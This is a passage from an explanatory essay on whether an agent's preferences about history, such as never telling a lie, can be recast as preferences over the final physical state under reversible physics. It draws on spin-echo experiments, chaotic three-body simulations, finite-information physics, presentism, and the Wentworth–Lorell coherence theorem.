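This is true for every $\Delta\omega$, so all the spins come back into step at $2\tau$. Hahn himself used two equal quarter-turn pulses, which in his idealised calculation bring back half of the signal. Just before the echo, the spins look as disordered as they would in equilibrium, but their joint arrangement still contains the order the first pulse created.

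The echoes weakened as Hahn waited longer, because spins disturbed their neighbours and molecules drifted into places where the field was different. *Loschmidt Echo* (2012) explains that Hahn's method reverses the turning of each spin but not the interactions between spins, which were the main cause of the decay. Later experimenters reversed the interactions too. John Waugh and colleagues used a sequence of radio pulses to do this approximately in a solid, and *Reversibility of dynamics and multiple-quantum coherences* (2014) describes this as the first reversal of a many-body system. *Time-reversal in a dipolar quantum many-body spin system* (2024) reports a reversal in a gas of highly excited atoms. The experimenters flipped the sign of the interaction by changing which atomic states represented the spin, and a demagnetised system became magnetised again.

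In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2025) carried out a larger and more controlled experiment on a processor with 103 working qubits. They ran a random sequence of operations forwards, flipped a qubit some distance from the one they planned to measure, and ran the sequence backwards. They then applied an operation to the qubit to be measured and repeated the first three steps. Trying 50 to 250 random sequences at each setting let them see how much the outcome depended on the details of the sequence.

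Without any reversal, a measurement soon stopped depending on those details. The spread between sequences shrank exponentially and was below 0.01 by the ninth cycle of operations. With the reversals it shrank much more slowly and was still above 0.01 after 20 cycles. In another test, the team used the reversed signals to find an unknown setting of one operation in a 34-qubit sequence. The details had therefore survived the scrambling, although a simple measurement at the end could no longer detect them.

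Even this machine loses information about its past fairly quickly. The typical error in a two-qubit operation was 0.15%. In a separate benchmark, Google Quantum AI estimated that the overall fidelity (roughly, how closely the real state matched the intended one) fell to 0.001 after 40 cycles. The team also rescaled the echo measurements to compensate for errors. Zangara and Pastawski (2017) write in *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* that a unitary system would keep a precise memory of how it began, but imperfect control and outside disturbances always limit how much of it an experimenter recovers. The lost information may still be in the surroundings, but the echo experiments can't show whether it is. Like the test with three nuclei, they support reversibility for systems that people can control.

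### How many digits a reversal needs

A simulated system has no surroundings to disturb it, so a simulation can isolate the effect of limited precision. In *Numerical verification of the microscopic time reversibility of Newton's equations of motion*, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2018) simulated three bodies moving under gravity, with masses 3, 4 and 5, starting at rest at the corners of a right-angled triangle. They ran a second simulation with one body displaced by $10^{-10}$, stopped both at time 100, reversed every velocity and continued to time 200.

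The gap between the two simulations grew slowly at first. After a close approach around time 28.6, it began to grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 2.1 units of time. One body escaped around time 63, and by time 100 the gap had grown a billionfold, to about 0.1. As the simulations ran back to the start, the gap shrank, and both systems returned close enough to their separate starting positions to recover the original displacement. This required an error tolerance of $10^{-24}$ and numbers 136 bits long, or about 40 decimal digits. Less precise runs failed to return.

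Portegies Zwart and Boekholt conclude that chaos does not make Newton's laws irreversible, and that earlier simulations failed to reverse because numerical errors accumulated. They also tried a program that does its arithmetic in whole numbers, so that every rounding step can be undone exactly. It always returned to its starting point but calculated the close encounters wrongly, so a reversible simulation can still give the wrong past.

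Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, extended the test to 1,212 starting arrangements of three equal masses at rest. At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the simulations failed to return. The fraction that failed depended on the accuracy $\epsilon$ as

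$$\log_{10} f = 0.029\,\log_{10}\epsilon + 0.15,$$

so ten more decimal digits only halve it. At $\epsilon = 10^{-70}$ the formula still gives just over 1%.

They then applied the formula to systems of three black holes, each of a million solar masses, about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart and with no overall rotation. A parsec is about $10^{51}$ Planck lengths, and the Planck length is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. According to the formula, up to 5% of such systems would need an accuracy finer than a Planck length. Boekholt and colleagues call these systems fundamentally unpredictable.

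This result doesn't show that these black holes have more than one past. Boekholt and colleagues acknowledge that perfect accuracy would restore the reversibility of Newton's laws. Their conclusion about real black holes depends on whether disturbances of that size exist and what they do, which Newtonian simulations can't determine. The effect of such disturbances also varies from case to case. In *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024), simulations with starting positions only 1/320 of a Planck length apart still formed a mixture of regular and chaotic regions, and a tiny disturbance changes the outcome only in the chaotic ones.

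Air is far worse than three black holes. A molecule in a room travels about $\ell = 70$ nanometres between collisions and has a radius of about $r = 0.2$ nanometres. If its direction is wrong by a small angle $\theta$, it reaches the next molecule displaced by $\ell\theta$, and this changes the direction in which it bounces off by roughly $\ell\theta/r$. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about 350:

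$$\theta_n \approx \theta_0\left(\frac{\ell}{r}\right)^n.$$

The mathematician Émile Borel considered what would happen to a gas if a gram of matter moved by one centimetre on a distant star. If the star is 4 light-years away, the change in its gravity deflects neighbouring molecules relative to each other by an angle of roughly $10^{-100}$ between one collision and the next. Each collision multiplies this angle by about 350, so it becomes large after about forty collisions, around six billionths of a second after the change in gravity arrives. The physicist Michael Berry considered a still weaker disturbance, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe, and found that its effect becomes large after only fifty to sixty collisions.

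These estimates treat molecules as tiny billiard balls. Real molecules are waves, and quantum mechanics blurs their paths after a collision or two, so there is no exact path to calculate. The estimates still show what a classical reconstruction of the party would involve. Each collision uses up about 2.5 decimal digits of precision, and a molecule has about 7 billion collisions a second. Working back 18.5 years from midnight would require about $10^{19}$ digits for every position and velocity in the kitchen, and an exact description of the incoming gravity and light.

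### Do physical quantities have that many digits?

Del Santo and Gisin think that physical quantities do not have infinitely many digits. They argued in 2019 that classical determinism assumes they do, which they call the principle of infinite precision. Typical real numbers contain an infinite amount of information, but a theoretical limit called the Bekenstein bound allows only a finite amount in a finite volume. They conclude that we shouldn't assume the digits beyond this limit exist.

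They replace each real number with a finite-information quantity, a list of propensities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, where $q_j$ is the objective tendency of the $j$-th binary digit to become 1. The digit contains $I_j = 1 - H(q_j)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the entropy of a coin with that bias. A settled digit, with $q_j$ equal to 0 or 1, contains one bit, and a completely open one, with $q_j = \tfrac12$, contains none. The total information must be finite, and beyond some point all the digits are completely open. Newton's equations stay the same, but two systems in identical states can develop differently as their open digits become settled.

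This is a threat to the past as well as the future, which is easiest to see in a standard model of chaos called the baker's map. Its state is a pair of binary numbers, $x = 0.x_1x_2x_3\dots$ and $y = 0.y_1y_2y_3\dots$. Each step removes the first digit of $x$ and puts it at the front of $y$:

$$x \to 0.x_2x_3x_4\dots, \qquad y \to 0.x_1y_1y_2\dots$$

This is reversible with infinitely many digits, because $y$ stores every digit that has left $x$, latest first. If $x$ begins 0.110, then after three steps $y$ begins 0.011. But if $y$ can have only three settled digits, the next step pushes out the oldest, and no fact about the present then determines what it was.

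In their 2022 paper, Del Santo and Gisin develop this idea of an open past. They assume that the universe is finite and can store at most $N$ bits, about half describing the past and half the future. A past event needs only a 0 or a 1 for each possibility, whereas a future event needs a propensity that may take many digits. The same number of bits therefore covers more of the past than of the future, which would explain why we know more about yesterday than about tomorrow. As time passes, storing new events erases the oldest ones. If $n$ different events could have happened at some remote time, each then has a weight of $1/n$, and there is no fact about which one happened.

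The main weakness is the step from the Bekenstein bound to missing digits. The bound limits how many states of a region a measurement could distinguish with certainty. A single qubit has only two such states, but its quantum state has continuously variable coefficients, which standard quantum mechanics takes to be exact. The division of the bits into two halves is also an assumption, and Del Santo and Gisin present the whole construction as a toy model. They say that their version of classical physics makes the same predictions as the usual one, so no measurement could decide between the two.

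*Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) similarly concludes from chaos and quantum randomness that the universe is not "guaranteed to have a definite past". But quantum randomness erases the past only if something like collapse is real, so this argument adds little to the earlier exception. The finite-digits view is a more independent challenge. Even if that view is correct, the lie of 2031 probably won't have been erased by 2050, because the oldest events are erased first and we still have good evidence of events billions of years earlier.

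### Can the present make a statement about the past true?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about presentism, the view that only the present exists. Many think a true statement needs something in the world to make it true. In 2050, the statement "The agent lied in 2031" is a problem for presentists, because 2031 and the neighbour who heard the remark no longer exist. Philosophers who think past times are as real as the present can say that the event in 2031 makes the statement true.

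Reversible physics seems to offer presentists an answer, since the complete present and the laws together imply that the agent lied. But implying something is different from making it true. A receipt may prove that somebody bought a loaf of bread, but it was the purchase that made this true. The answer also depends on what laws are. Some philosophers think that laws of nature are summaries of the patterns in everything that ever happens. On that view, the laws depend on past events, so a presentist can't use them to explain why there are truths about those events. The answer works better for presentists who think that laws exist in their own right and govern what happens.

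The present and the laws can imply the past only if the laws are reversible. If two different pasts lead to the same present, the present and the laws can't imply either one. Some presentists reply that if someone once lied, the world now has the basic property of having contained that lie, whatever its particles are doing. This preserves the truth about the past, but critics say it just adds whatever fact the theory was missing. It would also make it trivial to turn a preference about history into one about states, because the state would include the history by definition.

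The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted that the present might have more than one possible past. Del Santo and Gisin report that he held that if all the effects of an event have disappeared, so that even an omniscient mind could not infer it from the present, we can no longer say that it took place, only that it was possible. He found this consoling, because it meant that time might eventually remove a person's worst moments from reality as well as from memory. Michael Dummett described a similar position, in which every history compatible with the present has an equal claim to be the real one. Del Santo and Gisin note that Dummett thought this consequence undesirable, but they are more comfortable with it and accept that some statements about the remote past are neither true nor false.

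Truth about the past can also depend on the observer. *Is the Past Determined?* (2020) discusses an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which a measurement Bob made on Sunday has no definite result for Alice until he tells her at noon on Monday. It becomes true for her only then that his needle pointed up on Sunday.

If Łukasiewicz is right, no remaining fact distinguishes two histories that lead to exactly the same present, so at midnight the agent's preference has no truth to depend on. A ranking of states would then leave nothing out. But the agent wanted never to tell a lie, and in 2031 it was true that the agent was telling one. An agent that cares about this has no reason to object less to the lie because its last trace has disappeared.

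## Rewriting a preference about history as a preference about a state

From here on, we assume that the laws carry each microstate at time $T$ back to exactly one history. We can then turn a preference about history into a preference about a state by giving each microstate the value of the history we get by running it backwards.

### The construction

Write $E(h)$ for the microstate in which a history $h$ ends, and $H(s)$ for the one history that ends in the microstate $s$. The agent already has a utility function $U$ over histories. Define

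$$v(s) = U(H(s)).$$

Running the end of a history backwards returns the same history, so $H(E(h)) = h$, and therefore

$$v(E(h)) = U(H(E(h))) = U(h).$$

This meets the definition of a state preference in the first section. If the agent ranks $h$ above $g$, then $v$ ranks the end of $h$ above the end of $g$, and ties remain ties. Lotteries come out the same as well. If a lottery gives each history $h_i$ the probability $p_i$, then

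$$\sum_i p_i\,U(h_i) = \sum_i p_i\,v(E(h_i)),$$

so an agent that maximises expected utility would make the same choices with either function.

A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* suggested a two-valued version, in which a state scores 0 if it appears in a highly ranked history and −1 if it doesn't. The commenter thought this would technically work, but only because an agent that ranks states would be imitating an agent that ranks histories.

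The construction doesn't need the laws to be fully reversible. A suitable $v$ exists exactly when histories that end in the same microstate have the same utility, since otherwise $v$ would need two values for one state. If the laws merged two histories in which the agent was honest throughout, $v$ would still exist, because both histories have utility 1. It would not exist if an honest history and a dishonest one ended in the same microstate. Reversible laws rule out such merging, so a suitable $v$ exists whatever the preference is about.

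### What the new preference looks like

The reversible grid from the previous section is small enough for us to do the rewriting by hand. Suppose somebody prefers that the middle cell is never live between steps 0 and 4, and we want to express this using only the rows at steps 3 and 4. Number the cells outwards from the middle, and write $a_i$ for cell $i$ at step 3 and $b_i$ for cell $i$ at step 4. Running the rule backwards gives the middle cell at the earlier steps:

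$$\begin{aligned}
\text{step 2:}\quad & a_{-1}\oplus a_1\oplus b_0\\
\text{step 1:}\quad & a_{-2}\oplus a_0\oplus a_2\oplus b_{-1}\oplus b_1\\
\text{step 0:}\quad & a_{-3}\oplus a_{-1}\oplus a_1\oplus a_3\oplus b_{-2}\oplus b_0\oplus b_2
\end{aligned}$$

Each line equals 1 if an odd number of its cells are live. The rewritten preference is that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are dead and that each of the three groups contains an even number of live cells. In the earlier table, all five cells in the group for step 1 are live, so the middle cell must have been live at step 1, and it was.

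This condition mentions only the last two rows, but it is a peculiar thing to want. Cells three places away from the middle matter, and changing any one cell in a group can turn a good final state into a bad one. Someone given only the list of groups would have trouble guessing that it was about the middle cell's past. This rule is also unusually simple, and if $f$ were the rule of the Game of Life, the condition would not reduce to odd and even numbers.

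For the agent that prefers never to tell a lie, $v$ gives 1 to every microstate at midnight that traces back to a history without a lie, and 0 to every other. Byrnes sketched what someone with complete knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power might write down for this kind of function. The first line would require a certain air molecule to have a speed between 34.2894583000000 and 34.2894583000001, the next would set a condition on another molecule, and the list would continue for a googolplex more lines (1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros). In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he calls the result "some unfathomably complicated preference over the microscopic configuration of atoms".

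But his intervals are far too wide. They fix each speed to about 15 digits. By the billiard-ball estimate in the previous section, that is enough to follow a molecule back through only six collisions, or a little under a billionth of a second. He also has more lines than he needs. The matter within 24 light-years of Earth, most of it in stars, has an entropy of very roughly $10^{60}$ in natural units, so it has something like $10^{10^{60}}$ microstates. A list with a line for every honest microstate would have far fewer than a googolplex lines.

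The preference's complexity also depends on how somebody writes it down. "Run the state back to the start of 2026 and check whether the agent told a lie" is one sentence. It relies on the laws of physics and a definition of lying, but the original preference needed that definition too. One participant in an online argument about such rewritings claimed that a moral rule recast as a goal would need a description about $2^{10^{80}}$ bits long on any computer that could exist. This seems far too high. Shah's utility function, which rewards an agent for following its policy, is hardly longer than the policy. Running the laws backwards adds only the length of the laws to the description, although nobody could ever do the calculation.

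The short version mentions the past, however. So $v$ is mathematically a function of the state, but the only manageable way to specify it is to describe the history and then say which states come from it.

Quantum mechanics has an exact form of the rewriting for a question about a single earlier moment. Let $P$ be the operator (a projector) that stands for "the agent is lying now", and let $W$ be the operation that moves the complete quantum state from 2031 to midnight. The probability of a yes in 2031 is

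$$\langle\psi_{2031}|\,P\,|\psi_{2031}\rangle = \langle\psi_T|\,W P W^\dagger\,|\psi_T\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is the probability of a yes at midnight to a different question, $WPW^\dagger$. $P$ concerns the agent and a few seconds of conversation, while $WPW^\dagger$ concerns a joint property of the house, the escaped light and everything else the remark has affected. A preference about never lying involves many moments, and measuring at one moment can disturb the results at later ones, so it doesn't generally reduce to a single operator. The definition $v(s) = U(H(s))$ still applies, provided we specify which branch the preference is about.

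### Five places in a ring

In most models of decision-making, the agent stands outside the state. The state of a chess game, for example, is the position on the board, and the players supply the moves. The next state depends on the present one and on an action $a$ that the model doesn't explain:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

Even if anyone who knows the latest action in a model like this can undo it, a state can still have more than one possible past, so the model isn't necessarily reversible in the sense that each state has a single past.

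Imagine five places in a ring, numbered 0 to 4. A walker starts at 0 and takes five steps, each one place to the left or one place to the right. A step to the left undoes a step to the right, and the other way round, so every step is reversible in this weak sense. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible walks. A walk with $r$ steps to the right has $5 - r$ to the left, and it ends at

$$r - (5 - r) = 2r - 5 \equiv 2r \pmod 5,$$

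which is the remainder when $2r$ is divided by 5.

| End place | Steps to the right | Number of walks | First step right | First step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A walk of five steps to the right ends at 0, and so does a walk of five steps to the left. A walker who prefers never to go left would give the first walk a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. A function of the end place must give both walks the same value, so it can't represent this preference.

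Even a preference about a single step can be impossible to rewrite as a preference about the end place. Byrnes's example of a preference that isn't about the future is a rule against turning left at a particular moment, which ranks every history containing that left turn equal last and every other history equal first. If the rule applies to the first step of the walk, the end place never shows whether the walker obeyed it, because each end place in the table can be reached by walks that began in either direction.

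Adding a log to the state solves the problem. The state then consists of the place and a strip of five cells, which start blank, and each step writes R or L in the next cell. The 32 walks now end in 32 different states, so the construction works again for every preference about walks, as long as nothing erases the log.

Some addition of this sort is unavoidable. A sequence of $k$ binary choices can go $2^k$ ways. To tell all the sequences apart, a system needs a different final state for each, so if it has $N$ states, then

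$$2^k \le N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \le \log_2 N.$$

A system with five places can store at most two choices, since $\log_2 5$ is about 2.3. The ring can't store even two, because going right then left ends in the same place as going left then right.

A particular preference may need much less than a full log. Suppose the agent makes 100 remarks a day from the start of 2026. By midnight on 1 January 2050 it will have made 876,600, and a log of which ones were lies, at one bit per remark, would take about 110 kilobytes. But a 20-bit count of its lies would be enough to tell whether it had ever lied, and so would a single bit that changes from 0 to 1 at the first lie and then stays at 1. However, updating that bit is not reversible on its own, because after a lie it is 1 whether it was 0 or 1 before. In a reversible world, the information about its earlier value would have to end up somewhere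 else.

### Putting the agent inside the state

The ring allows 32 walks from the same starting state because nothing in that state determines the direction of each step. Suppose a mechanism determines it instead, such as a paper tape with five marks, one for each step. The full state is now the place together with the tape. There are $5 \times 32 = 160$ such states, and at each step every one of them has exactly one predecessor, because the tape still records the direction of the step just taken.

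A walk of five rights and a walk of five lefts still both end at place 0, but with different tapes beside the walker. The walker's instructions serve as a log, so nobody had to add one.

The argument works for any mechanism. If an agent acts differently in two histories with the same surroundings, its mechanism must have been in a different condition in each. The complete states therefore differed at that moment. Under reversible laws different states never merge, so they still differ at $T$. The difference can leave the mechanism, however. A computer that resets itself after every conversation may look exactly the same in both histories because the difference has moved into its surroundings as heat.

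This solution creates a problem for an agent making a decision. If the complete state at the start of 2026 includes the agent, and the laws are deterministic, only one final state can follow, so the agent has no alternatives to rank. To plan, an agent has to compare possible actions, usually by treating its own action as a free input and asking what would happen after each one. That brings back the model with actions from outside, where different histories can lead to the same final state unless the rest of the state preserves a difference between them.

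A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* found a related difficulty with ranking whole histories that contain the agent. Suppose that in one of the best histories, an AI system plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying whatever the other player did last. An AI system that simulates many strategies, finds that tit-for-tat scores best and adopts it isn't in that history, because searching through strategies and then playing tit-for-tat is a different internal process from simply playing it. The commenter expected that an AI system's model of the world would in practice treat the system itself as somewhat separate from everything else. This seems likely, and if so, the description the agent plans with may not determine a unique past, even though a physicist's description of the agent does.

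### One function for each date

The function $v$ gives the right values at midnight on 1 January 2050 and generally the wrong ones a second later. By then the particles have moved, and the microstates that come from an honest history are different microstates. For a later time $T'$, we have to run the state back to $T$ first:

$$v_{T'}(s) = v_T\big(F^{-(T'-T)}(s)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the law that advances the state, including the agent, by one time step, and a negative power of $F$ means running the law backwards. The same microstate can therefore be worth 1 on one date and 0 on another.

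Suppose a walker on a ring of five places always moves one place to the right. Its place alone determines its next place and its previous one, so this world is deterministic and reversible. The walker starts at place 0 and is back there after 5, 10 and 15 steps, having completed one, two and three laps. If the preference is for exactly one lap, place 0 is worth 1 at step 5 and 0 at step 10. No function of the place alone can give both values, because the place doesn't show how many laps the walker has done.

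Every finite reversible world eventually has this problem. A world with $N$ states must repeat one within $N$ steps. The first state it repeats must be its starting state, since any other would have two different predecessors. It then repeats the same cycle forever. Including a clock in the state only makes the cycle longer, because a clock with finitely many positions returns to its first one.

The traveller who goes round the bay avoids the problem only because he never returns to exactly the same state. If he and the rest of the world did return to the exact microstate of the morning, he could not rank the state after two trips above the state after one.

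For the lying example, this matters only in principle. A world with $10^{10^{60}}$ microstates has no prospect of repeating itself by 2050, and the fixed deadline gives the date. It matters more for an agent that prefers never to lie and has no deadline, because no single $T$ is then the right one. We would have to give the agent a separate function for each date, or one function that takes both the date and the state. Byrnes counts someone who cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 as having preferences purely about future states. The construction can combine the two, since the microstate in 4000 fixes the one in 3000, but the function must be specific to the year 4000.

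### Why the argument proves too much

Nothing in the construction requires $T$ to come after the events that the agent cares about. If the laws are deterministic as well as reversible, the complete state at any time $t$ belongs to exactly one whole history, which we can write as $H_t(s)$. Then

$$v_t(s) = U(H_t(s))$$

expresses the same preference as a ranking of states at time $t$, whichever time we choose. We could choose the start of 2026, before the agent has spoken to anybody, or the first moment of the universe (if it had one).

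So a person who wants to own a house in ten years has a preference about how matter was arranged more than 13 billion years ago. The rewriting works just as well for preferences that aren't about events. The same commenter on Byrnes's post imagined somebody who wants one number inside a neural network to be as high as possible, whatever the network does. This is technically a preference about a history, because the network exists at the start of the history in which somebody runs it. The construction also makes it a preference about the air in 2050.

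If reversible physics shows that all preferences are really about future outcomes, the same steps show that they are all about the Big Bang. A defender of the rewriting might answer that the agent can influence 2050 but not the Big Bang. That difference is surely important, but the rewriting doesn't use any facts about what the agent can influence.

In the world with the random coins and the wall that nothing can erase, the present fixes the past but not the future. A preference about which coins landed heads can therefore be rewritten as a preference about the last state, but not as one about the first. If our world were like that, a late state would be special. But the usual reason for thinking that the present fixes the past is unitarity, which also lets the complete quantum state fix the future.

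In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo doubts that our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics. He also replies that if preferences about histories can be rewritten as preferences about states, then preferences about states inherit their problems. This second reply is enough to stop the rewriting from helping coherence arguments.

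Shah's twitching robot shows that the same problems arise for preferences about states. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every microstate that traces back to a history in which the robot twitched whenever its policy required it, and 0 to every other microstate. The robot maximises this function, which is defined over states at $T$. The same construction works for any other policy. Someone can therefore defend Yudkowsky's argument by saying that all agents care about states, but in this sense the premise is trivially true and rules out no policy.

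### What a coherence theorem needs

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, published a small theorem in 2024 that makes this trade-off precise. In their setting, an agent sees the complete state at each step and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. Only the state at the final time $T$ has value.

If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell set that case aside as trivial. They prove that some policies are optimal only in that case. Their simplest example is an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. For staying to be optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so all must be equally good.

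The general proof, slightly rearranged, goes as follows. Take any state at any time, and suppose that by following its policy the agent would finish in $X$. Suppose that by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy it would finish in $Y$. If the policy is optimal, then

$$v(X) \ge v(Y).$$

A policy that satisfies all the inequalities of this kind is optimal, because in a problem with finitely many steps, if no single change of action helps, no combination of changes does either. If chains of these inequalities lead from every final state to every other, all the values must be equal, and the policy is optimal only in this trivial case. Otherwise, some group of final states has no inequality requiring a state outside the group to have at least as high a value as a state inside it. The policy is then optimal if we assign 1 to every state in that group and 0 to the rest.

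The ring provides a good test. Consider a walker whose policy is to step right from every place at every time. One step to the left, followed by steps to the right, makes the walk end two places further left than it would have done. Optimality therefore requires $v(X) \ge v(X-2)$ for every place $X$, and going round the ring gives

$$v(0) \ge v(3) \ge v(1) \ge v(4) \ge v(2) \ge v(0).$$

All five values are equal, so a walker who always steps right, wherever he is and however many steps remain, can't care where he ends up. (If he only came within $\epsilon$ of the best available result from every place and time, the values of any two places could differ by at most $4\epsilon$.) He might still have a preference about the walk itself, such as liking to step right.

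This argument involves no money and nobody tries to exploit the walker, which Wentworth and Lorell see as an advantage over stories about pizza and pennies. The argument also shows how much an observer has to know. Someone who sees the walker start at place 0, move right five times and end at place 0 can say that he wanted to be there. The contradiction appears only once we know what he would do from other places. A participant in the discussion that followed objected, more basically, that the theorem starts by assigning values to outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually aim to derive such values from preferences. That seems fair, though the theorem still separates policies that some interesting set of final values could explain from policies that none could.

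Byrnes pointed out an exception. If the agent always starts in the same state and no two paths ever merge, the possible paths branch like a tree, and each final state lies at the end of exactly one path. If we then assign 1 to the final state the agent reaches and 0 to all the others, whatever the agent did was optimal. The ring with a five-cell log is a tree of this kind. When the state includes the log, the walker who always steps right is maximising a preference for a final state in which the log has five Rs, and the chain of inequalities no longer forms a loop.

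Under reversible laws, the complete physical world has no merging paths either. Another participant doubted this because two algorithms with very different running times can compute the same function. But the slower algorithm typically uses more electricity and warms the room more, so the complete physical states differ. Wentworth accepted Byrnes's exception as "technically correct", but noted that the theorem is about agents that observe the entire state, which no real agent can do at the level of microstates.

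A third participant in the discussion explained the exception with an example about a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. The agent can reach either room from either door. Suppose it would choose room A if it came in at the front and room B if it came in at the side. If only the final room matters, this is a mistake unless the rooms are equally good. Now let the final state include the route, and add 3 for any route that goes straight ahead. Going straight leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If we say that A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, the totals are:

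| Entrance | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 | A |
| Side door | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | B |

"Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are now separate outcomes, so the agent never faces the same choice twice. The choice that looked inconsistent is the best one from each door.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem depends on having no rewards before the end. If we could attach rewards to earlier steps, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. They compare this to an electric field. Suitably arranged charges can produce a field of any shape, but away from the charges the field must obey strict equations. Similarly, they expect coherence to constrain an agent mainly when it acts at a distance in time from the things it cares about.

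An agent that only wants a certain house to be standing in 2050 goes many years without rewards and can reach the same result in many ways. For the agent that prefers never to lie, every remark matters. Assigning all the value to the microstate at midnight formally gives this agent 24 years without rewards, but the theorem still does not constrain what it does, because no two of its possible paths lead to the same microstate.

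## Counting the records that survive

Someone who finds a footprint on a beach can tell that a person walked there without knowing the speed of a single grain of sand. Records like this are a second way to learn about the past from the present, and people use them all the time. They don't require running the laws of physics backwards.

A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued from this that preferences about states and preferences about histories overlap more than Byrnes had allowed. The commenter imagined a world with an "author's logbook", into which somebody writes every event as it happens. An agent that cares about history could then care about what the logbook contains at the end. Write $r(s)$ for everything that the records in a state $s$ show. With $E(h)$ again standing for the state in which a history $h$ ends, a preference about records can replace a preference about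 history if some function $u$ satisfies

$$U(h) = u\big(r(E(h))\big) \text{ for every history } h.$$

This requires any two histories with different utilities to leave different records. The commenter accepted that the replacement depends on the records being accurate, but thought the world contains so many records that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently. Byrnes doubted that anyone would design an AI system around a literal logbook. Nobody kept a logbook at the neighbour's party, so the argument depends on how many ordinary records an event leaves and how long they last.

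### How a record works

A record needs something in a known condition, its ready state, such as smooth sand or unexposed film. An event changes it, and the change lasts for a while. Anyone who knows the ready state and sees the later condition can infer that something happened in between.

Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, explains this with a room full of fast-moving balls and several pendulums that hang almost still. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging, and friction slowly brings it back to rest. If you walk in and find one pendulum swinging widely, you can infer that a ball hit it recently, but you can't infer in the same way that a ball is about to hit one of the others.

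The inference is a strong one. Suppose the swinging pendulum has a thousandth of a joule of energy and the room is at 300 kelvin. The probability that it would have this much energy by chance, from the jostling of the air and the rope, is roughly

$$e^{-\Delta E/kT} \approx e^{-2.4\times10^{17}},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A collision is a far better explanation, even if collisions are rare.

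Rovelli gives three conditions that together are enough to produce records:

- The two systems must interact so weakly that they don't reach a common temperature during the period in question.
- The system that leaves the marks must start out hotter than the system that keeps them. (For the balls and pendulums, "hotter" means having more energy of motion on average.)
- The system that keeps the marks must settle down slowly compared with the time the record has to last.

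Meteorites and the Moon's surface satisfy all three, and so do people walking on sand. The remark at the party does badly on the third, because its sound faded almost at once and the neighbour soon forgot it.

When a ball gives energy $\Delta E$ to a pendulum, and friction then turns this energy into heat, the total entropy rises by about

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\Delta E}{T_m} - \frac{\Delta E}{T_e}.$$

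Entropy is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of microstates that look alike on a large scale. $T_m$ is the temperature of the system that keeps the marks (the memory) and $T_e$ that of the system that makes them (the environment). Rovelli argues that the information in a record has to come from this increase, and derives a limit on it:

$$I < \frac{C_m (T_e-T_m)^2}{k\,T_e T_m}\left(1 - e^{-\tau_m/\tau_{em}}\right).$$

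Here $C_m$ is the heat capacity of the memory, $\tau_m$ is how long the memory takes to settle, and $\tau_{em}$ is how long the two systems take to reach a common temperature. The limit allows more than a trillion bits in slightly more than a gram of sand, which has a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin. This assumes the sand is at 300 kelvin, its surroundings are at 301, and it settles a million times faster than the temperatures even out. So this limit wouldn't stop the present from containing a record of every remark the agent made, but most marks don't last.

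### Why records are of the past

The laws that govern the balls and pendulums work equally well in both directions of time, so they can't explain by themselves why a swinging pendulum is evidence of an earlier collision rather than a later one. They even seem to give the wrong answer about the past. Suppose you know only that the pendulum is swinging now, and you treat every microstate that fits this as equally likely. In almost all of these microstates, friction will make the pendulum swing less a minute from now. Because the laws are symmetric, it was also swinging less a minute ago in almost all of them, and random jostling, rather than a ball, built up the swing.

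We reject this conclusion because we assume the pendulum was hanging almost still earlier. We may have a photograph of it at rest, but the photograph is evidence only if the film was blank before, and the same question then arises about the film. The philosopher David Albert argues that this chain of ready states has to end with the assumption that the universe began in a particular large-scale condition of very low entropy. He calls this assumption the Past Hypothesis. Given this assumption, histories in which pendulums start swinging by themselves are extremely improbable.

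The low entropy is hard to locate, because cosmologists usually describe the matter of the early universe as being in equilibrium, with its entropy as high as possible. Rovelli (2018), in *Where was past low-entropy?*, argues that some common answers to this puzzle give gravity too large a role. His 2020 paper explains that the matter was out of balance with the size of the universe. Because space expanded so quickly, hydrogen and helium fell out of equilibrium with each other early on and have stayed out of it since. When stars turn hydrogen into helium, they release energy that drives most of what happens on Earth, including the making of records. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, had conjectured, more radically, that the entropy of the past is low only relative to the large-scale features that creatures like us interact with.

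Physicists disagree about how much of the direction of memory follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. In a footnote to *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, David Wolpert treats remembering an event as inferring it accurately from present information alone, and says such inferences rely crucially on the second law. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes Wolpert's earlier distinction between memories that work like a computer and memories that work like a photograph. The photograph kind needs less precision and computation, but it has to be prepared first. Wolpert argues that in practice this preparation raises the total entropy, which ties such memories to the past.

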